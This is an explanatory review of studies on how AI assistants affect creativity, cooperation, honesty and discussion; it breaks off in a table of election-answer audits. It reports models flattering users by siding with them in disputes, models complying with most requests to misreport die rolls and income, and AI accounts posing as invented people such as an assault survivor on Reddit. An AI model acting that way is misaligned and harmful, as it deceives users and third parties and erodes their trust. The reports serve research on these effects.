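*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five sets of ideas from four studies and compared people's ideas with those of GPT-3 and GPT-4. The models' ideas were less varied in every comparison, although the difference ranged from small to very large. The models produced these ideas by themselves, whereas people who use an assistant may reject its suggestions or combine them with their own, so the loss of variety in assisted work could be smaller.

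Writers have little reason to prevent this loss, because each one gets a better story from the assistant while readers and other writers bear the loss, much as in the public goods game. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) argues that groups therefore have to change how they organize their work and protect a stage in which members develop ideas independently. For example, a team could have everyone write down their own ideas before anyone opens the assistant.

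### How similar the models are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that AI assistants are too similar for using different ones to preserve variety. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 replies from each model to each request. Software converted each reply into a list of numbers and measured the similarity between lists, with 1 as the maximum. Replies by the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

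Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much these numbers prove. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between replies to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8.

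Some of the original effect remained under this stricter test. The same-request pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also confirmed that models favor a few ideas. When asked for a metaphor about time, 15 newer models mentioned a river in 80.5% of replies. *Artificial Hivemind* had described two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original replies that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined. Many rarer ideas made up the rest.

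The lack of a human comparison was a more serious gap. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also often choose the same metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors but did not use the submissions because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the dispute about similarity scores by asking models for single words. The first version, from July 2026, covered 44 models, and the October version covers 105. Parikh asked each model up to eight times to name a member of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and to "pick a word". Across all models, "oak" made up 95% of the trees named, and "hammer" made up 95% of the tools. When models could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 tests, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the total.

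Parikh could compare the models' answers with earlier records of the examples people name in 20 of the categories. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. This is better evidence than the similarity scores that the models' answers are unusually alike, although the requests were much simpler. A model that knows a user's garden or climate might suggest a different tree, and the census gives little-used and popular models equal weight.

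The habit of giving the same answer is harmless when the answer is an oak, but it could matter when people ask for a product, a painter or a place to visit. In the census, 94% of the answers for car brands were Toyota. Rival carmakers could lose customers if people followed that suggestion. An accuracy test would miss this effect because no answer to such a question is wrong.

The narrowing seems to begin when developers turn a base model into an assistant. Parikh examined intermediate versions of three open models and found that training on example conversations moved them furthest toward the common answers, while later stages changed them little. This fits an earlier experiment in which Padmakumar and He had people write essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback. Parikh reports that the loss of variety came from InstructGPT.

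Users can recover some variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the share of classifiable replies that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but that ideas from different models remained similar. Models also tend to make the same second choice. When models in the census named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time.

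## Experiments on cooperation, honesty and willingness to make amends

Game theory explains how loyal assistants could undermine cooperation, but real people don't always follow advice. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which an AI advises people, makes decisions for them or joins a game as a player.

### Advice in a game of shared risk

In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had 1,283 people play a collective risk game. In each of five rounds, five players received 10 tokens each, worth 5 cents apiece, and decided how many to put into a common pool to protect the group from a fictional flood. If the pool reached 30 tokens, everyone kept the tokens they had not contributed. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that the flood would come and everyone would earn nothing in that round.

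Unlike in the public goods game, a selfish player can do better by contributing. If the other four give 6 tokens each, a fifth player who also gives 6 keeps 4 for certain, while one who gives nothing has a 20% chance of keeping 10, an average of 2. Players are tempted to hold back because they hope the others will fill the pool without them.

In some groups, players made a first choice, chatted with a language model for at least 30 seconds and then made their final choice. The model had instructions to nudge them subtly toward larger contributions in some of these groups and smaller ones in others. A personalized version also used each player's answers to a short questionnaire about how they liked to divide money with a stranger. It told self-interested players that contributing was insurance for their own earnings. When the aim was to lower contributions, it told cooperative players that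 others would exploit their generosity.

| What the group received | Average contribution, in tokens | Rounds in which the group reached the target | Average bonus per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 6.30 | 75% | $0.68 |
| Fixed messages urging high contributions | 6.35 | 75% | $0.70 |
| AI urging cooperation | 6.62 | 86% | $0.72 |
| AI urging cooperation, personalized | 6.57 | 84% | $0.71 |
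| AI urging selfishness | 5.62 | 51% | $0.54 |
| AI urging selfishness, personalized | 5.41 | 41% | $0.49 |

Personalized cooperative advice raised contributions by 4% over the whole game. It raised them more than any other treatment in the first round, but the effect then faded, even though players kept chatting with the AI about as much as before. Personalized selfish advice cut contributions by 14%, and its effect was significant in every round.

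These modest changes had large consequences because groups' contributions were so close to the target. Five players without advice gave an average of 31.5 tokens in total, just above the 30 they needed, while five with personalized selfish advice gave about 27. The people who received selfish advice also earned less themselves. But everyone in a group had the same kind of adviser, so it is unclear whether a single user could have profited from selfish advice at the others' expense.

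Møller and colleagues give only a partial explanation for why selfish advice had the stronger effect. The selfish AI asked for bigger changes, usually 2 or 3 tokens less, whereas the cooperative AI usually asked for 1 token more. Players also objected more often to suggestions that they give more. The starting point probably mattered too, because groups without advice already succeeded in three-quarters of rounds, leaving more room for decline than for improvement. A fairer comparison would have both AIs ask for changes of the same size, in a game that groups win about half the time without advice.

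The advice mainly affected players whose inclinations it went against. Cooperative players changed their usual contributions only when the AI urged selfishness, and self-interested players gave significantly more only when they received personalized cooperative advice. Most earlier experiments had found that AI help did little to increase cooperation. Møller and colleagues suggest this was because those assistants supplied information without trying to persuade anyone.

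### Advice after a quarrel

Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to promote selfishness, but a sycophantic one may do so by taking its user's side. Cheng and colleagues first measured how often models take the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by the forum's readers. On average, the 11 models tested sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

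The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not.

People who discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right than those who talked to the other model. They were also 10% less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behavior. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people felt 62% and 43% more in the right and were 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

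Sycophantic replies had about the same effects whether their tone was warm or neutral, and whether people thought a human or an AI had written them, so changing the assistant's tone or labeling its replies as AI-written would probably not help much. One possible cause of the effects is that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Users had little reason to object, since they rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions.

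Every participant received either approval or disapproval, so part of the difference may come from disapproving replies making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. The researchers had asked for ambiguous and fairly mild conflicts, partly to avoid distressing anyone.

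Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested an ordinary assistant on a decision about real money. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers. Each decision-maker chose in advance how much of a £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

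The AI affirmed what the user wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. This comparison is fairer to the AI than one with Reddit, where people are expected to argue, as Maier and colleagues point out. Despite the difference in affirmation, donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

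The result is weak evidence that AI advice is harmless. The gap of £4.60 between AI advice and no advice has a margin of error of nearly £6, so the true effect could be anything from a slight rise in donations to a fall of about a third. The AI and human advisers gave similar advice, which is a better reason to expect a small effect. When they named an amount to donate, both suggested about £36 on average. Yet when the researchers asked the same model how it would divide the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. How much a model gives when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to what it will recommend to a user who wants to keep some of the money.

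### Delegation and dishonesty

An assistant can also take over a task in which its user would profit from cheating. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and were paid according to the reported results, with 1 cent for a one, 2 cents for a two and so on. Some reported the results themselves, while others had a simple program do it. The researchers varied how participants instructed the program.

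| How the rolls were reported | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | 95% |
| The participant wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 3, report 3" | about 75% |
| The participant chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The pattern was almost the same in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues attribute it to people's discomfort with seeing themselves as cheats. That discomfort is easier to avoid when turning a dial toward profit, which can leave the details to the machine, than when writing a rule such as "if 3, report 6", which spells out the lie.

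The 15% figure probably exaggerates the difference. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would have had a 14% chance of counting as honest. The main findings also held when the researchers measured how much the reported rolls were inflated, but careless choices would increase that inflation too.

People usually instruct an assistant in ordinary language, as they would a colleague. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for both a human and a machine. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions requested some cheating, and they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans. When asked to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time, even though they earned more by complying, while the models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) complied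 about 95% of the time.

In a second task, closer to everyday life, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax. The models complied less often here, but they still complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Users also asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked humans to, intending machines to declare 83% of the income and humans 85%.

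A reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity did not stop most of the models from cheating in the die task. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls worked best, especially when the researchers added it to the end of the user's message. That is hard to do in a real product, because a developer would have to foresee every kind of cheating and ban each one. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The dial's effect does not depend on the model, because it comes from what people are willing to ask for.

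Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that it made people more prosocial in the kind of game that Møller and colleagues used. This may be because people who instruct an agent in advance must decide what they want for the whole game, and can't react to a disappointing round by giving less.

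### How people treat someone who delegates

Cooperation also depends on how people react when an AI makes decisions for the other side. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five short games in pairs. Sometimes an early 2023 version of ChatGPT made the decision for one of the players. That player still received the money, so treating the AI badly took money from a real person.

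People treated their partners worse when ChatGPT made the partners' decisions than when the partners decided for themselves. They trusted them with money 62% of the time instead of 74%, and cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game for two, 49% of the time instead of 56%. The results were similar whether the partner had chosen to delegate or the computer had assigned ChatGPT at random. Letting the partner personalize ChatGPT beforehand with seven questions about their character did not make people treat them better.

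Some of this suspicion was misplaced. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so people who defected were exploiting a reliable partner. In the trust game, one player sends money, which is tripled, and the other decides how much to return. People had good reason to be wary in this game, because ChatGPT returned little.

When players could not tell whether their partner had delegated to AI, they behaved as they did toward a human, even though they expected others to delegate often. This gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, since those who disclose it could be worse off. Players delegated slightly more when they could do so secretly (41% of decisions, compared with 38%).

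That effect may not last. Dvorak and colleagues gave players no feedback between games, so no one could learn from experience that ChatGPT cooperated. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with an 80% chance after each round of playing another with the same partner. People who knew that their partner was GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not communicate. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round to only 85%.

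When they could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, though the gap was no longer clear by the last three games. The AI nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, so there was little lost cooperation for further conversation to restore. People seemed to rely on this. Under the same rules, their most common strategy against the AI was to keep cooperating, while against a human it was to copy the partner's last move.

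Anwar and Georgalos's experiment shows that people readily cooperate with an AI they can talk to. It can't show whether people would be more suspicious of an AI than of a human if they couldn't chat with either, because it did not test pairs of humans without a chat.

### When bots compete with people for trust

AI agents may also enter a community as participants, as a seller's chatbot does in an online market. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) examined how this affects trust among the people already there. Each round of the game had one investor with 10 points and two candidates. The investor could ask the candidates a question and then either keep the points or send them all to one candidate. Points tripled to 30 when sent, and the candidate returned as many as they had decided to. Players met new partners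 in each round, so no individual could build a reputation.

Some groups consisted only of people. In others, half of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, and nobody told the players. The bots returned 19 points on average and the human candidates in the same groups about 11, so an investor gained roughly 9 points from a bot and 1 from a person. The bots' messages were about two and a half times as long as the humans', which in principle made the bots easy to tell apart.

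Investors nevertheless chose humans and bots about equally often. They expected bots to return 13.7 points, far fewer than the bots did. Their expectations of humans were close to accurate at first but became too high, and in the last round they expected 13.7 points from humans who returned 9.7. Investors had apparently noticed that the candidates were generous as a group, but not that the bots were more generous than the humans, so they gave the humans credit for the bots' behavior. They made a worse choice than they could have in 43% of rounds, compared with 32% in the groups without bots.

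In a second experiment, an icon showed which candidates were bots. This put bots at a disadvantage at first, and investors who sent their points to someone chose a human 59% of the time in the first two rounds. After seeing what bots returned, they chose a human only 42% of the time in the last five rounds. Over the whole game, disclosure reduced investors' average loss through poor choices from 3.9 to 2.7 points per round.

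Disclosure therefore has a short-term drawback and a later benefit. This fits with the suspicion Dvorak and colleagues found among people who had no chance to learn. A label is most useful where people deal with bots repeatedly and can see the results, and less useful for a one-time purchase such as a house.

Human candidates returned about as much with disclosure as without it, even though competition from generous bots could have pushed them to return more. Investors continued to overestimate how much these candidates would return. If the same thing happened in a real market, customers would gain, but people who are no less honest than before would lose business to machines.

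These bots had no instructions about strategy, and GPT-4o was generous by default. A company that pays for an agent may instruct it to keep as much as possible. Investors who had learned to trust anything with a bot icon would then be easy to exploit, so labeling an agent only as an AI could become misleading.

### From small games to workplaces and politics

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the die rolls, and players in the flood game could earn at most $2.50 on top of a fixed payment. People may be more easily swayed by advice when so little depends on their choice. Higher stakes could make them more careful about advice but would also make cheating more tempting, so it is hard to guess whether these experiments overstate or understate the effect of advice.

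Köbis and colleagues cite research in which cheating on die rolls predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. This supports using the test to identify dishonest people, but it is weaker support for the idea that a vague interface would triple or quadruple fraud in an accounting department, where auditors can read the instructions an employee gave the machine.

Players in the flood game were anonymous strangers who saw only the group's total. Colleagues and neighbors usually expect to meet again and can often see who did their share, so selfish advice should affect them less. However, a worker may consult the same assistant for years rather than for five rounds, which could increase its influence.

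Politics also involves much larger groups than the flood game. A player in a group of five controls a fifth of the tokens, so the group will often fail without that player's contribution, and the cooperative AI could use this fact to persuade self-interested players. The same argument would be false in a city of a million people that needs to save water during a drought, because no single household's use decides the outcome. An honest assistant would have to appeal to fairness or duty instead, and the flood game offers little evidence that this works on people who care mainly about their own gain.

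The experiments on quarrels involved relationships that people cared about, so they are more relevant to families and workplaces than games with tokens are. But Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation. To find out whether sycophantic advice damages relationships, researchers would need to follow up weeks later and ask both sides whether anyone had apologized.

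## Experiments with AI help in discussions between people

An AI can help people write messages to each other by softening an angry reply, suggesting the next sentence of a post or drafting a statement for a whole group. Readers then respond partly to words the writer did not choose alone, and those words may also affect the writer.

### Rephrasing an argument

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an AI assistant could improve political arguments between strangers. In October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, 1,574 Americans joined online chats about gun laws, each with someone who disagreed with them. In some pairs, one person had an assistant running on GPT-3. On every other turn, it offered three rewordings of the message that person was about to send. One restated the other side's point to show understanding,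 one acknowledged that the other person's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. Writers could edit a suggestion or keep their own words, but they accepted the suggestions about two-thirds of the time.

The assistant helped its users' chat partners most. People whose partner had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats, on questions such as whether they felt understood. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect political opponents in general, and this effect was about 6 points in chats that lasted long enough for all four planned interventions. The assistant's users did not rate the conversation any higher, but they also became more respectful of opponents.

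Opinions on gun laws changed no more in chats with the assistant than in ordinary chats. Argyle and colleagues regarded this as a success, because they had designed the assistant to change a message's tone but not its position. When they contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no remaining benefits. The 6-point figure is less certain than the others, because only 44% of participants were in chats that reached full length, and the comparison assumes that the assistant did not influence who stayed.

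### When people suspect a machine

In the gun-law chats, only the person with the assistant saw a tutorial about it, so partners may have thought the extra politeness was the writer's own. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of AI help from the effect of suspecting it. They had 219 pairs discuss a policy issue in a messaging app. They randomized whether each person could use "smart replies", the short ready-made answers also found in Gmail, and did not tell the other person.

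Smart replies made up 14% of the messages. The researchers randomly assigned access to them, so they could estimate the effect of the replies separately from the effect of people's suspicions. People whose partners used more smart replies felt closer to them and rated them as more cooperative. But people who suspected their partner of using smart replies rated the partner as less cooperative and more domineering, even when the researchers controlled for actual use. People were also poor at guessing whether their partner was using smart replies, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use.

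The result about suspicion is only a correlation. People may suspect that a machine is writing because they already find their partner cold. Newer research makes it more plausible that suspicion itself causes some of the bad impression. *Human 2.0?*, a review from 2026, reports that people who believe AI helped write a message often see it as less authentic and trust the sender less, particularly when the message is emotionally important. The review attributes this mainly to the impression that the sender avoided personal effort. An apology is one example, since much of its value comes from the effort behind it.

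People therefore have a reason to hide AI help, as they did with delegated decisions. When they hide it, readers who cannot tell who used AI may also suspect people who write everything themselves.

The company that supplies the suggestions can also influence a conversation's tone. In a second experiment with 291 pairs, Hohenstein and colleagues found that conversations were more negative when the app offered negative replies than when it offered positive ones. Almost all of the difference came from the ready-made replies, so the suggestions did not noticeably change what people wrote in their own words.

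### Writing help that shifts the writer's view

Longer suggestions can affect what the writer thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media was good for society, and in the other that it was bad.

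People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. An assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the opposite direction.

On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help, and the assistant also influenced the posts of people who took four to six minutes, so participants were not simply accepting suggestions to finish quickly. The assistant was one-sided, but only 10% of those who already agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed said that its suggestions were unbalanced.

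*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, describes two later experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. That is a little less than an eighth of the scale, similar to the effect of the persuasive chatbots described earlier, although the issues and scales differed. The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions.

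The same suggestions had less influence when people read them as fixed text. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from writing the argument, not only from seeing it. Warning participants about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model of slanted editing, the AI changes only what readers see. If writers also move toward the AI's position, as they did in these experiments, the population's average opinion could shift further than the model predicts. But the experimenters deliberately made the assistants argue for one side, and an ordinary assistant may have a much weaker slant. Neither set of experiments shows how long the change in opinion lasts.

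### AI tools in small online discussions

When everyone in a forum has AI help, people both write and read AI-assisted text. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) recreated this situation in January 2025 with 680 Americans in groups of five. Each group held three ten-minute discussions, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and a universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others each had one of four tools running on GPT-4o.

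| Tool | What it offered | Effect on participation | Ratings compared with groups without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | An assistant in a sidebar | Longer comments | Lower for comments in general and for replies received |
| Conversation starter | Ideas for opening a comment | Longer comments, more even participation, better chance of a reply | Lower for comments in general and for replies received |
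| Feedback | Advice on a draft | Longer comments | Lower for replies received |
| Reply suggestions | An agreeing, a neutral and a disagreeing reply | Longer comments | Slightly higher for replies received, but the evidence is weak |

The chat tool increased the average comment length from about 19 words to 29. Participants used it to check facts as well as to write, and fact-checking made up 40% of their requests during the discussion of oats. Only 13% to 16% of the comments in these groups directly repeated text from the assistant.

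None of the tools clearly improved the discussion for readers, and all four increased the number of "dislike" reactions. In written feedback, participants often described AI-assisted comments as generic, impersonal or robotic. Participants in groups with a tool believed that 38% to 44% of the other members were using AI, while those in groups without a tool believed that 14% were.

Suspicion could explain part of the lower ratings, because participants who had a tool could guess that the others had it too and might have judged their comments more harshly. Ratings from independent readers who did not know which groups had AI could show whether the comments themselves were worse. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of participants, because members of a group influence each other and there were only about 25 groups for each tool.

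The reply suggestions show how a convenient feature could reduce open disagreement. Participants chose the agreeing reply 49% of the time and the disagreeing one 21%. They chose agreement more often when discussing basic income (51%) than cats and dogs (43%), which Møller and colleagues interpret as a wish to avoid conflict on sensitive subjects. People may also avoid conflict this way without AI, so the experiment does not show that the tool made them more agreeable.

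### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it, to test whether the comments could change people's minds. Unlike participants in the experiments described above, the forum's members had not agreed to take part. The software developer Simon Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers used dozens of accounts and that a person reviewed the comments before they went online.

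The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the bot accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a sexual assault survivor and a domestic violence counselor. Members who replied to the supposed survivor could not know that this person did not exist, and had no chance to refuse to take part in the experiment.

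The forum's moderators revealed the experiment on April 26, 2025. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called it unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's top lawyer called it an "improper and highly unethical experiment" and said the company was considering legal action. The university said the results would remain unpublished, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

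Without published methods and data, the experiment provides no sound evidence of how persuasive such accounts are. Even with them, the effect of a good argument would be hard to separate from the effect of a lie, because an invented survivor's story may persuade readers who take it as testimony. People who ask others to challenge their opinions are also probably easier to persuade than most.

The episode does show that AI accounts, with some human checking, could operate in a busy, well-moderated forum for about four months. Reddit said it had not known about them. The discovery may also have made members more suspicious of each other, although nobody has shown this.

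### A machine that drafts group statements

An AI can also openly take part in a discussion as a mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who debate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

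Each member of a small group, usually of five, writes a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs. Another model uses each member's paragraph to predict how that member would rank the drafts. The software treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election in which every member counts equally and similar drafts do not split the vote. Members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way, and the members vote again.

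To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers accounted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals and had no round of critiques, so the result does not show that the machine is better than an experienced mediator.

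The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. In a separate test, they also ranked revisions made with their critiques higher than revisions made without them, so they did not just prefer whatever they saw last.

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the share of members on one side of a question and the share on the other. In a group of five, the gap is 60 percentage points when the split is four to one and 100 when the group is unanimous, so each person who joins the majority adds 40 points. The gap grew by about 8 points on average, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions showed no change.

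In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged about as much when the human mediator's statement won, so a good statement of common ground may be what helps, whoever writes it. If so, the AI's main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while a person takes several minutes.

### Minorities and the drift of opinion

Because a mediator that seeks broad approval could simply write what the majority wants, the researchers estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the text. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the critiques. Members' opinions still moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

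Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the UK population, in three weekly online sessions. Groups again became less divided. There was some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

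Similar movement in separate groups could mean that people found the same arguments convincing, or that the same AI had influenced them all. The researchers found no significant link between a slant in the statements and the direction a group moved, but the estimated link was positive, so the test does not rule out a modest influence. The system also could not check facts, and the sessions left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include, so a group that started with a shared misconception could have ended with a well-written statement of it.

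### Objections to machine-made consensus

Critics question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas did not treat consensus as the purpose of debate, so a system that optimizes for it may work against his idea of people reasoning freely together. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of training data, target and voting method reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues respond to the general concern by arguing that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. This defense is reasonable, but it means that high approval of a statement does not prove that the group has agreed on what to do.

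Equal votes in the simulated election are fair only if the system predicts everyone's preferences equally well. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the system's developers acknowledge that it may misread people who write in nonstandard English or have trouble explaining their views. Some people may also stay away, and a statement cannot represent people who never submitted an opinion. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes separate research in which certain groups were much less willing to accept AI mediation.

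The developers tested groups of at most five people, although they expect newer models to handle hundreds of opinions at once. Weinberg (2026) expects AI to make structured dialogue possible among tens of thousands of people, but argues that democratic institutions cannot yet govern it. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a faster mediator does not save participants time, since they still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. People would then no longer reconsider their own views as part of the process, so the 2024 results would not apply to this approach.

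### Where group coordination fails

The Habermas Machine receives every member's opinion on one question at once. Most groups spread their preferences and decisions over many messages, and they often rely on assistants designed for one person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, the September 2026 review of 58 studies, explains that the usual chat format labels all human input as coming from one "user", and that assistants are trained to give that user a good answer. Such an assistant can easily lose track of who said what.

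The review describes several ways this harms group decisions. Assistants that gather information from colleagues may leave out someone who knows an important fact, ask overly narrow questions, or stop too early. Assistants that plan group trips have omitted some travelers' preferences. An assistant with a shared memory may keep relying on a tentative idea after the group has changed its mind.

Assistants can also burden people or damage their relationships. Automated requests for information take up colleagues' time. When people share an account, one person may find another's private questions about a disagreement and confront that person. Some users have responded by deleting their history or leaving out sensitive details, which protects them but gives the assistant less information.

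Among the studies reviewed, the only tested remedy for poor coordination was a system that detects missing information and requests it from another participant's assistant. None of the studies demonstrated a reliable way to turn several people's preferences into a workable and fair plan. Researchers had tested a response in 27% of the 118 cases of risk recorded in the review and had only proposed one in another 59%.

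These figures do not measure how often groups have problems, because the review included only studies that identified a risk. It also excluded papers that presented a system for several users without identifying a specific risk, so it may have missed some remedies.

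## Audits of the answers that public assistants give

Auditors test the assistants that companies offer to the public, whereas in most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided how the assistant should behave. Auditors ask fixed questions and grade the answers against facts checked in advance. Published failure rates for election questions range from about 5% to 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the auditors asked and what they counted as a failure.

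### What counts as a failure

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni audited six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation. They wrote 15 questions about how to vote in each of ten US states, consulted current and former election officials, and compiled a full answer to each question from official sources. In June 2026 they asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on. A language model flagged possible mistakes, and seven analysts then graded the answers.

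Six percent of the English answers were inaccurate, another 6% were outdated, and 16% were correct on the main point but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or a required step. An auditor could therefore report a failure rate of 6%, 12% or 29%, depending on which of these count as failures (the three figures add up to 28% because of rounding).

Two other audits from 2026 show the same spread. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarizes a study that the consulting firm Dewey Square Group carried out for Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg, 2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news.

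| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues, voting questions in English | Inaccurate | 6% |
| | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
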